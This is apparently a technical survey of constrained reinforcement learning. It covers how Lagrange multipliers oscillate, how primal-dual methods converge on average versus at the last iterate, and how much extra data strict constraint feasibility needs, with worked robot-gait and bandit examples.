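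In practice λ often rises. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) explains that an agent typically can't satisfy its constraint until it has learned the task, so λ grows at the start of training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) found that λ and the cost oscillated throughout training. The update accumulates past violations, so λ keeps rising until the cost is back at its limit, and by then λ is too high. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this accumulation to integral control in engineering. Stooke and colleagues reduce the oscillations by making the update also respond to the current violation and how fast it is changing.

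Even a multiplier that fell at every update could have an unbounded sum. If λ_t = 1 + 1/(t+1), the sum exceeds 1,000 after 1,000 updates, and the average stays above 1.

The robot that chooses a gait once per episode now has only two options, walking and running, with returns rescaled to 0.8 and 1.0. As before, running ends in a fall 20% of the time and walking never does. Each update multiplies the odds of running by exp(0.2η(1−λ)). Running becomes more likely when λ is below 1 and less likely when λ is above 1, so the running share can fluctuate around a value between 0 and 1 only if λ averages about 1. The third term of the theorem then stays near K/η however long training lasts.

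Because the robot makes only one choice, γ is effectively 0 and the simplified K is 1−χ. With χ = 0.05 and η = 1, the bound never drops much below 0.95. The best permitted policy earns 0.85 and always walking earns 0.80, so even a robot that never learned to run would have a gap of only 0.05.

### Reward can fall between updates

Theorem 2 is about the last iterate, but the argument above only adds up the gaps over all updates. To go from the average gap to the last one, the proof assumes that reward never falls from one update to the next. That holds for ordinary natural policy gradient with exact advantages, but a constrained update raises reward minus λ times the probability of failure, which it may do by lowering reward.

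Suppose the two-gait robot runs half the time and λ has reached 1.5. With η = 1, the next update lowers the share of running to 47.5% and the reward from 0.900 to 0.895. This is the correct update if the failure limit is 0.05.

The proof in the appendix leaves out such losses because it computes one term of the change in reward with the old policy's actions instead of the new policy's. That term is λ times the change in the probability of failure, and it is negative when the new policy is safer. A policy's average advantage over itself is zero, so using the old policy's actions makes the term zero.

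### A version of the bound that holds

The exact remainder leads to a sound bound on the average gap. The multiplier's own update, λ ← max(0, λ + β(F_t − χ)), implies

λ_{t+1}² ≤ λ_t² + 2βλ_t(F_t − χ) + β²

If λ starts at zero, adding up these inequalities shows that λ_t(χ − F_t) averages at most β/2. The updates that lower reward contribute at most another β/(1−γ). With exact advantages, the average gap is therefore at most

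log(A)/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + β(1/2 + 1/(1−γ))

The last term doesn't shrink unless β does. For γ = 0.99 and β = 0.04, the multiplier step size in the CSC experiments, the term is about 4 on a scale that ends at 100. If the designer sets β to 1/√T, the whole bound shrinks like 1/√T, which is slower than the 1/T rate in Theorem 2. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves the 1/√T rate for both the average reward gap and the average constraint violation.

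The failure limit χ doesn't appear in the corrected bound, but it does affect the failures. Since the multiplier λ rises by at least β(F_t − χ) at each update, the failure rate exceeds χ by at most λ_T/(βT) on average. If a stricter limit needs a higher multiplier, the robot may have to break that limit more before the multiplier is high enough.

### Why a stricter limit can need a higher multiplier

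At the optimum, λ is a shadow price, which *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes as the value of one more unit of the limited resource. Here, that resource is the permitted probability of failure. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) proves that tightening a limit by u lowers the best return by at least λ × u, where λ is the optimal multiplier before the change.

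Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the best return is a concave function of the limit, so each further tightening of equal size lowers the best return by at least as much as the one before. The optimal multiplier therefore rises or stays level as χ falls.

A third gait makes it rise. Suppose the robot can also jog, which earns 0.92 and ends in a fall 5% of the time.

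| Failure limit χ | Best permitted mixture | Return | Optimal λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Jogging and running | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.03 | Walking and jogging | 0.872 | 2.4 |

At the looser limit, the robot loses 0.08 of reward for each 0.15 reduction in its chance of falling. At the stricter limit, it has already stopped running and loses 0.12 of reward for each 0.05 reduction. If the robot could not jog, the ratio of lost reward to reduced risk would be constant, and the optimal multiplier would be 1 for every limit between 0 and 0.2.

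Ding and colleagues show that the optimal multiplier λ is at most the reward gap between the best permitted policy and a safer one, divided by the safer policy's slack ζ. If the gap is at most 0.2, a slack of 0.04 keeps λ at or below 5, while a slack of 0.01 allows it to reach 20.

### Smaller gains, but a nearer ceiling

Different failure limits can also produce different multipliers during training, even when the final multiplier is the same. Suppose the two-gait robot starts by running in 10% of episodes, so it earns 0.82 and falls 2% of the time. The multiplier λ starts at 0.5, with β = 10 and η = 1, and each round updates λ before the policy. With a failure limit of χ = 0.05, λ falls to 0.5 + 10 × (0.02 − 0.05) = 0.2. The odds of running then grow by a factor of exp(0.2 × 0.8), or 1.17.

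| Failure limit χ | λ in the first update | Reward gained in the first update | Ceiling | Updates to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.90 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0031 | 0.85 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.0023 | 0.83 | 4 |

A stricter limit keeps λ higher, so the robot gains less reward per update. It needs four updates to earn 0.83 under the strictest limit and three under the other two. But the strictest limit also permits the lowest maximum return, and the robot reaches that maximum sooner than it reaches the higher ones under the other limits. Whether strictness slows learning here therefore depends on whether we measure reward gained per update or time taken to reach the maximum.

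The outcome depends on where training starts. If λ started at zero, the three runs would be identical until the robot exceeded the strictest limit. If the robot started out running half the time, it would already be at the ceiling for χ = 0.1 but would have to unlearn most of its running for χ = 0.03. None of the runs in the table stops at its ceiling, because λ is still below 1 at that point. The robot keeps increasing its running, and breaks its limit, until λ reaches 1.

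Bharadhwaj and colleagues present the slower reward growth under stricter limits in the CSC experiments as support for Theorem 2. But a lower reward curve could mean that the robot is slower to approach the best return the limit permits, that this best return is lower, or both. Telling these apart would require estimating the best permitted return for each χ.

### Smaller steps

Strictness can also slow learning through the trust region. CSC's failure bound includes a term proportional to √δ that accounts for drift into unfamiliar states. To keep this term at a fixed fraction of χ, a designer who tightens χ from 0.05 to 0.01 must make δ 25 times smaller. The length of each policy step is also proportional to √δ, so steps become five times shorter.

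Dividing the step size η by five multiplies the log(A)/(ηT) term of the convergence bound by five, but the effect on the whole bound may be negligible. With ten actions and γ = 0.99, the other standard term, 1/((1−γ)²T), is larger unless η is below about 0.00023. The robot's progress can slow much more than the bound implies. In the two-gait example with χ = 0.03, cutting η from 1 to 0.2 lowers the first gain from 0.0023 to 0.0004.

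The critic may also slow learning by estimating danger poorly. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue that existing safe-exploration methods often produce overly conservative policies, or cost estimates so diffuse that they weaken the policy gradient. Their own critic varies its caution with its uncertainty. If they are right, a better critic could remove some of the slowdown without loosening χ.

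*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) gives a theoretical trade-off like the one Theorem 2 was meant to establish, but in a setting where the learner has to estimate the limit itself. According to its analysis, a learner that uses a strict estimate breaks the constraint less than one with a fixed limit but has higher reward regret, and a lenient estimate has the opposite effect. A designer can also blend the two estimates, although the theorems cover only the extremes. Higher regret means the learner loses more reward during training, but it doesn't show that each update improves the policy less.

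## Convergence rates with and without a constraint

The corrected error bound for the constrained learner shrinks like 1/√T after T updates, while the bound for ordinary natural policy gradient shrinks like 1/T. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10,000 updates at the first rate and 100 at the second. Both bounds assume exact gradients, so noise can't explain the difference. It comes mostly from how the usual methods handle a constraint, and later methods have removed much of it.

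### No multiplier picks out the best policy

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, illustrate the difficulty with a bandit, a problem in which the learner makes a single choice per episode, here between two arms. The first arm earns a reward of 1 and the second earns nothing, but the learner may pick the first at most 30% of the time. A learner that always picks the same arm must therefore pick the second and earn nothing. The best permitted policy picks randomly, choosing the first arm with probability 0.3.

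Putting a price on the first arm doesn't lead to this policy. If the learner picks the first arm with probability p, its reward minus λ times the excess over the limit is

p − λ(p − 0.3) = p(1−λ) + 0.3λ

The learner does best by always picking the first arm when λ is below 1 and the second when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, every p scores the same. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that fixing the multiplier, even at its optimal value, doesn't turn a constrained problem into an ordinary MDP.

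The usual methods look for the multiplier λ that minimizes the learner's best achievable score. In the bandit, that score is 1 − 0.7λ for λ below 1 and 0.3λ above it, so its graph has a sharp corner at the minimum. The slope doesn't flatten near the corner, so a multiplier that moves with a fixed step size keeps overshooting it. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) notes that this function is piecewise linear in constrained MDPs generally.

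### The policy and the multiplier chase each other

Primal-dual methods update the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) alternately or simultaneously. In the bandit, Lu and colleagues tested NPG-PD, which combines natural policy gradient with the usual multiplier update. In each round, NPG-PD multiplies the odds of the first arm by exp(η(1−λ)) and adds β(p − 0.3) to λ. The table shows the results of applying these two rules with the experiment's step sizes, η = 1.39 and β = 0.063, starting from equal odds and λ = 0.

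| Update | λ | Probability of the first arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 99.9% |
| 24 | 1.01 | Almost 100% |
| 49 | 2.08 | 28% |
| 108 | 0.99 | Almost 0% |
| 161 | 0 | 0.007% |
| 168 | 0 | 53% |

The multiplier λ passes 1 at update 24, but by then the odds are about 58 million to one in favor of the first arm. The learner needs another 25 updates to bring them back down, and meanwhile λ climbs past 2. λ then takes almost 60 updates to fall below 1 again, and until then it keeps pushing the learner away from the first arm, even though the policy already meets the constraint. After 168 updates, the learner is almost back where it started and the cycle repeats. Shrinking both step sizes in proportion would make the cycle longer but wouldn't damp it.

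The final policy therefore depends on when training stops. After 30 updates, the learner picks the first arm almost every time, and after 100 it almost never does.

### Guarantees for averages

Ding and colleagues introduced NPG-PD in 2020 and extended its theory in 2022. If the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action and gradients are exact, they prove that

average reward gap ≤ 7/((1−γ)²√T)

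average violation ≤ (2/ζ + 4ζ)/((1−γ)²√T)

With γ = 0.9, the first bound falls to 0.01 after 4.9 billion updates, compared with 20,000 for natural policy gradient without a constraint. The second also depends on the slack ζ. At a slack of 0.1 it requires about 42 billion updates, and halving the slack roughly quadruples that number. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions. For ordinary policy gradients, the same paper proves only a rate of 1/T^(1/4), or on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates. That result also requires a starting policy that earns at least as much reward as the best permitted one.

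These bounds apply to averages over all the policies in training, so a policy that stays far inside the constraint can offset one that breaks it. Over one cycle in the bandit, the average probability of the first arm is 29%, which meets the constraint and lowers the reward by only about 0.01. Yet 49 of the 168 policies exceed the limit, most of them by almost as much as possible.

The mixture policy has the same problem. A designer who draws a new policy for every episode will see the first arm about 29% of the time in the long run, which may be good enough for something like an energy budget. But a designer who draws one policy and installs it permanently has a 29% chance of getting one that breaks the limit, and that policy will probably pick the first arm almost every time. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) consider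 such guarantees unsuitable for safety-critical uses for this reason. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) add in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that letting violations cancel leaves the learning process itself unsafe.

Mixtures are also impractical because the designer has to store every policy from training, which could mean thousands of copies of a neural network. According to Lu and colleagues, practitioners usually deploy the last policy instead. The guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which in the bandit can be as bad as any other.

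CRPO avoids part of the problem by switching between raising reward and lowering cost instead of using a multiplier. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, argue that switching responds faster than a multiplier, which can take a long time to fall after the policy has met the constraint, as it does in the bandit. CRPO also returns a random draw from past policies, but only from those whose estimated cost was at most slightly above the limit. The drawn policy can therefore have a large violation only if its cost estimate was wrong, although its reward can still vary. The reward gap and the violation both shrink like 1/√T, so CRPO's proven rate is no better than NPG-PD's.

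Liu and colleagues were the first to improve on this rate without assuming that the learner can reach every state. Their method, PMD-PD, makes several policy updates for each multiplier update and penalises the policy for moving away from the previous one. The weight on the constraint in the policy update also depends on the current violation, not just the accumulated ones. These changes bring the average reward gap and violation down to the order of log(T)/T, which nearly matches the rate of natural policy gradient without a constraint. Unlike NPG-PD, which has to keep its multiplier below a cap that depends on the slack, PMD-PD can be run without knowing the slack. A variant with a slightly tighter constraint eventually has no violation, and its reward gap shrinks at the same rate.

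### Getting the last policy to converge

Most methods with guarantees for the last iterate add a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy. In the bandit, a bonus with weight τ makes the learner's best response to a given multiplier

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ−1)/τ))

The response now changes smoothly with λ, and at τ = 0.01, λ = 1.0085 gives p = 0.3. A smaller τ generally shifts the optimum less but makes the response more abrupt, so λ has to change in smaller steps.

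Dual descent uses this smoothness with two nested loops. The inner loop finds an almost optimal policy for the current multiplier, and the outer loop then adjusts the multiplier. The method in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) needs on the order of 1/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors, to solve the problem with the entropy bonus. For the original problem, Lu and colleagues list the method's rate as 1/ε² in general and log(1/ε) with a single constraint. *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin, Lavrik-Karmazin and colleagues, 2022) also reaches log(1/ε) with only a few constraints, although Lu and colleagues note that this rate applies only when ε is very small.

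These results also assume coverage, meaning that every state has some chance of being the starting state. For the walking robot, some episodes would have to start mid-fall. Liu and colleagues object that a safe learner should avoid dangerous states even at the start, so the assumption can fail in the problems where the constraint matters.

A bound with a good rate in ε can also have enormous constants. Ding and colleagues (2023) prove that the last iterate of their optimistic method, which predicts the next policy and multiplier before each real update, converges geometrically. The speed depends on the number of states and actions, the slack and the probability of the rarest starting state. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely starting states and 10 actions, with γ = 0.9 and a slack of 1. If the unspecified constant in the theorem is 1 and the other constants are as favourable as possible,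 the theorem guarantees that the squared distance to the optimum will halve only after about 3 × 10²⁹ updates.

The method works much better than that in practice. In the paper's experiment, it hardly oscillated and earned the highest reward of the four methods, while NPG-PD kept oscillating and ended with a policy that broke the constraint. A simpler method in the same paper adds penalties to both the policy and the multiplier. It oscillated only at first, but earned slightly less because the penalties shift the optimum. Its proven rate is 1/ε⁶. Lu and colleagues list this result as requiring coverage, although the original paper states it without that assumption.

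*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) presents C-PG, which handles continuous states and actions and several constraints. C-PG relies on gradient domination, meaning roughly that a policy with a small gradient must be close to optimal. Lu and colleagues report a rate of 1/ε² for an earlier version on finite problems, but again with constants that may be unbounded.

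*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, an earlier 2026 paper by Lu, Lin and colleagues, instead changes the objective by adding a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. In the bandit with a penalty weight of 10, the learner's best probability for the first arm is 40%, 35% and 32.5% in the first three rounds, so the violation halves each time. The method needs about 1/ε² rounds in general, but each requires solving a harder policy problem, which brings the total to 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. On simulated control tasks, it performed about as well as established methods such as constrained policy optimization.

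### One policy update at a time

Until recently, single-loop methods without a coverage assumption had very weak guarantees. Lu and colleagues list a rate of 1/ε¹⁰ for the method of Müller and colleagues, and that rate applies only to episodes of fixed length.

In their later paper, Lu and colleagues first show that dual descent reaches 1/ε² without the coverage assumption. They then cut the inner loop to a single policy update per multiplier update. If the multiplier takes small steps, the best policy changes little between steps, so one update can correct most of the error. A first version of the proof gives 1/ε⁵. If training starts close to the best policy for the first multiplier, each update roughly squares an already small error, and the rate improves to 1/ε^3.5. Getting that close takes only about log(1/ε) extra updates. With k policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent of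 1/ε is 2 + 3/2^k, or 2.75 for k = 2 and 2.375 for k = 3.

In the bandit, Lu and colleagues set the multiplier's step size, the entropy weight and a penalty on the multiplier all to 0.01. Starting from λ = 0, the learner still picks the first arm more than half the time for almost 150 updates, then settles at about 31% by update 170. The extra percentage point comes from the penalty on the multiplier. A guarantee for the last iterate therefore does not make the earlier policies safe.

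These settings are also far from those in the theorem. For ε = 0.01, the theorem requires a multiplier step of order ε^2.5, or about 0.00001 if the constants are about 1, which is a thousand times smaller than the step in these settings. In tests on two small grid worlds, with settings chosen by grid search, the new method converged faster than five earlier methods with last-iterate guarantees and didn't oscillate.

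### The rates side by side

The table compares how the number of updates grows with the required accuracy. It omits constants and extra logarithmic factors, so the figures for ε = 0.01 indicate only the order of growth. For the last-iterate methods, the count includes the inner loops.

| Method | Policy covered | Growth | At ε = 0.01 | Main conditions and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy iteration, no constraint | Last | log(1/ε) | 5 | Exact values |
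| Natural policy gradient, no constraint | Last | 1/ε | 100 | Exact gradients |
| NPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | Average | 1/ε² | 10,000 | Last policy may oscillate |
| CRPO, Xu and colleagues | Draw from policies that passed the cost check | 1/ε² | 10,000 | Stores past policies |
| PMD-PD, Liu and colleagues | Average | 1/ε | 100 | Two loops |
| Dual descent, Ying and colleagues | Last | 1/ε² | 10,000 | Two loops, coverage |
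| The same with one constraint | Last | log(1/ε) | 5 | Two loops, coverage |
| Cutting planes, Gladin and colleagues | Last | log(1/ε) | 5 | Two loops, coverage, very small ε |
| Regularised method, Ding and colleagues | Last | 1/ε⁶ | 1 trillion | Proof for one constraint |
| Optimistic method, Ding and colleagues | Last | log(1/ε) | 5 | Coverage, possibly unbounded constants |
| C-PG, Montenegro and colleagues | Last | 1/ε² | 10,000 | Coverage, possibly unbounded constants |
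| Regularised method, Müller and colleagues | Last | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | Fixed-length episodes |
| Augmented Lagrangian, Lu and colleagues | Last | 1/ε⁶ | 1 trillion | Two loops, coverage |
| Dual descent, Lu and colleagues | Last | 1/ε² | 10,000 | Two loops |
| Single loop, Lu and colleagues | Last | 1/ε^3.5 | 10 million | Good starting policy |

### Is the slowdown unavoidable?

For some methods, slow convergence is a property of the algorithm, so a better proof would not remove it. In the bandit example, NPG-PD with fixed step sizes keeps cycling, and its last policy never converges. Liu and colleagues cite a lower bound of order 1/√T for conventional primal-dual subgradient methods in constrained convex optimisation. They explain that this bound seemed to rule out a faster rate for constrained MDPs too, but they achieved one by changing the updates.

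The lower bound therefore applies only to one type of method. No known lower bound seems to show that every method needs more policy updates with a constraint than without one. A constraint can't make the worst case easier, since some constraints never rule out the policy the learner would have chosen anyway.

With exact values and a single constraint, the constraint can add little computation. The designer solves the ordinary MDP with a multiplier of zero and stops if the resulting policy meets the constraint. Otherwise, the designer solves it again with a multiplier high enough to guarantee a policy that does. Each later step solves it at the midpoint between the two multipliers and keeps the half of the interval that still has a policy breaking the constraint at one end and a policy meeting it at the other. Mixing the last two policies in the right proportion meets the limit exactly. The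 mixture's reward falls short of the best possible under the constraint by at most the width of the final interval times the largest possible violation, plus the error in solving each MDP.

For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and a slack of 1, 18 rounds of policy iteration with at most 107 updates each are enough, which is fewer than 2,000 updates in total. This compares with 70 for policy iteration without a constraint and 4.9 billion in the guarantee for NPG-PD. Reducing the slack to 0.1 raises the total to about 2,700. The total grows like the square of log(1/ε), and this result needs no coverage assumption.

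The designer can replace the mixture with a single randomized policy that has the same reward and cost. Lu and colleagues explain in the augmented Lagrangian paper that the frequencies with which a policy visits each state and takes each action determine the policy uniquely, so averaging these frequencies over the two policies gives the single policy. Writing a constrained MDP in terms of the same frequencies makes it a linear program, which standard software can solve. Liu and colleagues caution that this takes much more computation when there are many states and actions, and that it requires the transition table.

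Algorithms can also learn under a constraint without oscillating. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) compares algorithms that learn an unknown constrained MDP by solving linear programs with standard ones that use Lagrange multipliers. The linear programming algorithms kept regret under control even when a violation in one episode could not be offset by a safer episode. The standard multiplier algorithms did not, because their individual policies oscillated.

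Most of the large exponents in the table therefore come from using small policy and multiplier updates, or from loose analysis. A sharper proof and a better starting policy improved the rate from 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε^3.5 with the same basic updates. Small updates still have a practical advantage because they extend to neural networks, where a designer can neither solve each MDP exactly nor easily average two policies into one.

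## How much more data zero violation requires

A constraint can force every method to use more data when the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples and the policy it returns may not break the limit at all. Vaswani and colleagues proved a lower bound on the data needed by learners with a simulator and gave a method that nearly matches it. No known lower bound shows that a constraint forces every method to make more policy updates. The table omits constants and logarithms, and in every row the learner's policy has to come within ε of the best return the constraint allows.

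| Requirement | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| No constraint | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) |
| Relaxed feasibility: expected cost at most b + ε | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) |
| Strict feasibility: expected cost at most b | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and later costs count for less, just as later rewards do. Even strict feasibility limits only the expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the limit b. The guarantee holds with a probability the designer chooses, and it covers only the mixture policy, not each policy in it.

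### Why a small violation costs no extra data

The method samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and solves the estimated problem with a Lagrange multiplier. The solver reuses the same samples in every round, so extra rounds require more computing time but no more data.

For relaxed feasibility, the method first loosens the limit by 3ε/8, because estimation errors could otherwise rule out the best permitted policy by making its cost look slightly over the limit. The solver may overshoot the loosened limit by ε/4, and the true cost may exceed the estimate by another 3ε/8. These three amounts add up to ε, the permitted violation. The cost estimates therefore need an accuracy of order ε, which the learner needs for the reward anyway.

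### Why zero violation needs better estimates

For strict feasibility, the method has to tighten the limit by a margin u that is large enough to cover its errors. The margin lowers the return. To bring its expected cost down by u, the robot can follow the best permitted policy most of the time and the safest policy in a share u/ζ of runs. No policy earns more than 1/(1−γ), so this costs at most

u/((1−γ)ζ)

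With γ = 0.9 and a slack of 0.1, a margin of 0.01 means using the safest policy in 10% of runs. This could reduce the return by up to 1 point, out of a maximum of 10.

To keep the loss near ε, the margin has to be of order ε(1−γ)ζ, and the estimation errors have to be small enough for that margin to cover them. Making the errors ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. Vaswani and colleagues use a margin of ε(1−γ)ζ/40 in their proof, which in the example is 0.0000025 when ε = 0.01.

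The same paper illustrates the problem with a single choice between two actions. The first earns 1/(1−γ) but costs ζ more than the limit, while the second earns nothing and costs ζ less. The best permitted policy picks each half the time. If the learner overestimates the second action's cost by e, it picks that action too often and loses about

e/(4(1−γ)ζ)

With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 lowers the return by about 0.25. An underestimate of the same size makes the learner pick the first action too often and exceed the limit by about 0.005.

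### Why no method can avoid the cost

The lower bound comes from a family of problems that are hard to tell apart but have different best policies. In the robot example, the robot first chooses one of S + 1 tracks and then decides whether to run or stand still. Running earns 1 per step until the robot stumbles, after which it earns nothing and its cost rises. The expected cost of running exceeds the limit by an amount on the order of ζ, while the cost of standing still is below the limit by ζ. The best policy therefore mixes the two at random.

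One reference track has a single way of running. Each of the other S tracks has A ways of running, all slightly less steady than the reference track's, so the reference track is best. The proof then considers SA variants of this problem. In each variant, one way of running on one of the other tracks is slightly steadier than the reference track's, and the best policy runs that way.

Being steadier adds little reward directly, but it lowers the cost of running, so the robot can run more often. Suppose γ = 0.99, running has a return of about 100, the slack is 1 and running exceeds the limit by 1. The robot may then run half the time, for a return of 50. If a steadier way of running exceeds the limit by 0.99, the robot may run 50.25% of the time, so lowering the cost by 0.01 raises the return by 0.25, to 50.25.

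A difference in cost of order ε(1−γ)ζ can thus change the return by ε, so the learner has to check each of the SA ways of running for differences that small. If it samples one of them too rarely in the original problem, its data would be almost as likely in the variant where that way of running is best. The learner would then too often choose the reference track in that variant as well, and fall more than ε short of the best return.

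Detecting a difference of size e takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)³e²) samples. Setting e to ε(1−γ)ζ and multiplying by SA gives the strict bound in the table. The theorem requires ε to be small enough and γ to be close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on the number of states.

### What the ratio means

Strict feasibility needs 1/((1−γ)ζ)² times as much data as relaxed feasibility. The slack ζ can't exceed the maximum total cost, 1/(1−γ), so (1−γ)ζ is the slack as a share of its maximum. The next table shows the ratio for a robot with 1,000 states and 10 actions, at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. The last column assumes a simulator that produces a million samples per second.

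| Slack | Share of maximum | Data compared with relaxed feasibility | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 times | 28 hours |
| 5 | 50% | 4 times | 4.6 days |
| 1 | 10% | 100 times | 116 days |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 times | 32 years |

In the first row, the limit equals the highest possible cost, so no policy can break it and strict feasibility adds nothing.

These figures show how the data requirement grows but are not forecasts. With the constants in Vaswani and colleagues' proofs, the ratio for their method is about 39 times larger, so the factor of 100 at 10% slack becomes about 3,900. In their two-action example, the ratio is about 16 times smaller, so the same factor becomes about 6.

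The ratio shows how a tighter safety limit can slow learning per sample. Suppose the safest policy has a cost of 0.5. A limit of 1.5 leaves a slack of 1. Tightening the limit by 60%, to 0.6, reduces the slack to 0.1 and multiplies the data requirement by 100. As the limit approaches 0.5, the requirement goes to infinity. Under relaxed feasibility, the same change would not affect the bound.

A given slack is also a smaller share of the maximum when the horizon is longer. A slack of 1 is 10% of the maximum at γ = 0.9 but 1% at γ = 0.99. With that slack at γ = 0.99, strict feasibility needs 10,000 times as much data as relaxed feasibility.

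### Online learning and other settings

Later papers found a similar gap in other settings. The table shows how much more data strict feasibility needs than relaxed feasibility, according to their bounds.

| Setting | Extra factor | Is the dependence on slack unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, one constraint | 1/((1−γ)ζ)² | Yes |
| Online learning, episodes of H steps | (H/ζ)² | Yes |
| Long-run average reward | 1/ζ² | Yes |
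| Simulator, d constraints | (d/((1−γ)ζ))² | Yes, but the factor d² may be avoidable |
| Simulator, linear features | 1/((1−γ)ζ)² | Conjectured |

**Online learning.** A physical robot has to learn from its own episodes. In their 2026 paper on online constrained MDPs, Liu and colleagues prove that relaxed feasibility takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as without a constraint, while strict feasibility takes on the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). With H = 10 and a slack of ζ = 1, strict feasibility takes 100 times as many episodes. The lower bound for the simulator setting also applies to online learning because a simulator can reproduce ordinary episodes. If an online learner could beat the bound, running it inside a simulator would beat the bound there too.

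The online method explores by raising the estimated reward of uncertain actions and lowering their estimated cost, so the robot's early policies may break the limit. To compensate, the method tightens the limit by u = ζε/(2H), which reduces return by at most ε/2 per episode.

The number of episodes required depends on how long the margin takes to offset the violation caused by optimistic cost estimates. Over K episodes, this violation can add up to order √(SAH³K), while the margin offsets u per episode, or Ku in total. The margin offsets the full violation once K reaches SAH³/u², which equals 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

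The returned policy is again a mixture, so the guarantee doesn't make each episode safe. Keeping every policy safe during learning requires other methods. The paper describes its work as building on the assumption that a safe policy and its true cost are known. Its algorithm takes the slack as an input, and knowing the cost of a safe policy would give the designer at least a lower bound on that slack.

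**Average reward.** Designers of systems that run indefinitely care about the average reward per step. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) study this case with a simulator in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*. Both bounds grow in proportion to SA/ε² and to two measures of how slowly the system settles. One is the time a policy takes to reach the states it will keep visiting, and the other is how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost. Strict feasibility multiplies the data required by 1/ζ². The average cost lies between 0 and 1, so a slack of 0.1 again means 100 times the data.

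Wei and colleagues prove that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable, but the part of their lower bound involving settling time applies only to learners that sample every state-action pair equally often. Their method requires bounds on both measures and on the slack in advance, and its guarantee also depends on a technical condition on how much returns vary.

A robot might have several constraints, such as separate limits on falls, energy use and wear. For d constraints and a simulator, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives sample bounds of d·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility and d³·SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. The slack ζ is now the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy all the constraints at once. Adding a constraint therefore increases d and can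 also reduce ζ.

By these bounds, strict feasibility needs 2,500 times as much data when there are five constraints and the slack is 10% of its maximum. Part of that factor probably comes from the proof. Buckley and colleagues note that an earlier strict bound grows only in proportion to d, although it depends more heavily on the horizon. Ignoring constants, the earlier bound is smaller for four or more constraints at γ = 0.9. Their own method also requires the slack or a lower bound on it as an input, and they leave open how hard the slack is to estimate with several constraints.

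If a robot has too many states to sample each one, the designer can describe states and actions by a smaller set of features. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025) assume in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of features rather than the number of states.

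Their main theorem applies to any method for solving ordinary MDPs. If the method's estimation error is at most f, the returned policy falls short by at most 4f under relaxed feasibility and 16f/((1−γ)ζ) under strict feasibility. The second bound is larger by a factor of 4/((1−γ)ζ), so the ratio of the data requirements has the same form as in the original result.

### What a designer can do

A designer can estimate the slack before demanding zero violation. With one constraint and a simulator, Vaswani and colleagues show that estimating the slack ζ to within 20% takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples per state-action pair. The procedure ignores reward and searches for the lowest-cost policy, repeating the search with more data each time until the estimated slack is at least nine times the possible error. At γ = 0.9 and a slack of 0.1, this takes about 100,000 samples per pair, compared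 with 100 billion for strict feasibility at ε = 0.01.

If the slack is small, the designer may be able to increase it without loosening the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the robot's safest gait has a cost of 0.9. If the designer adds a kneeling action that lets the robot stay down with zero cost, the slack rises from 0.1 to 1 and the strict bound falls by a factor of 100. The extra action hardly increases the number of state-action pairs.

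The designer can also allow a small violation. If the limit of 1 is only a rough guess at what is acceptable, an expected cost of 1.01 may do no more harm than a cost of 1. If the designer allows it, the learner needs no more data than it would without a constraint.

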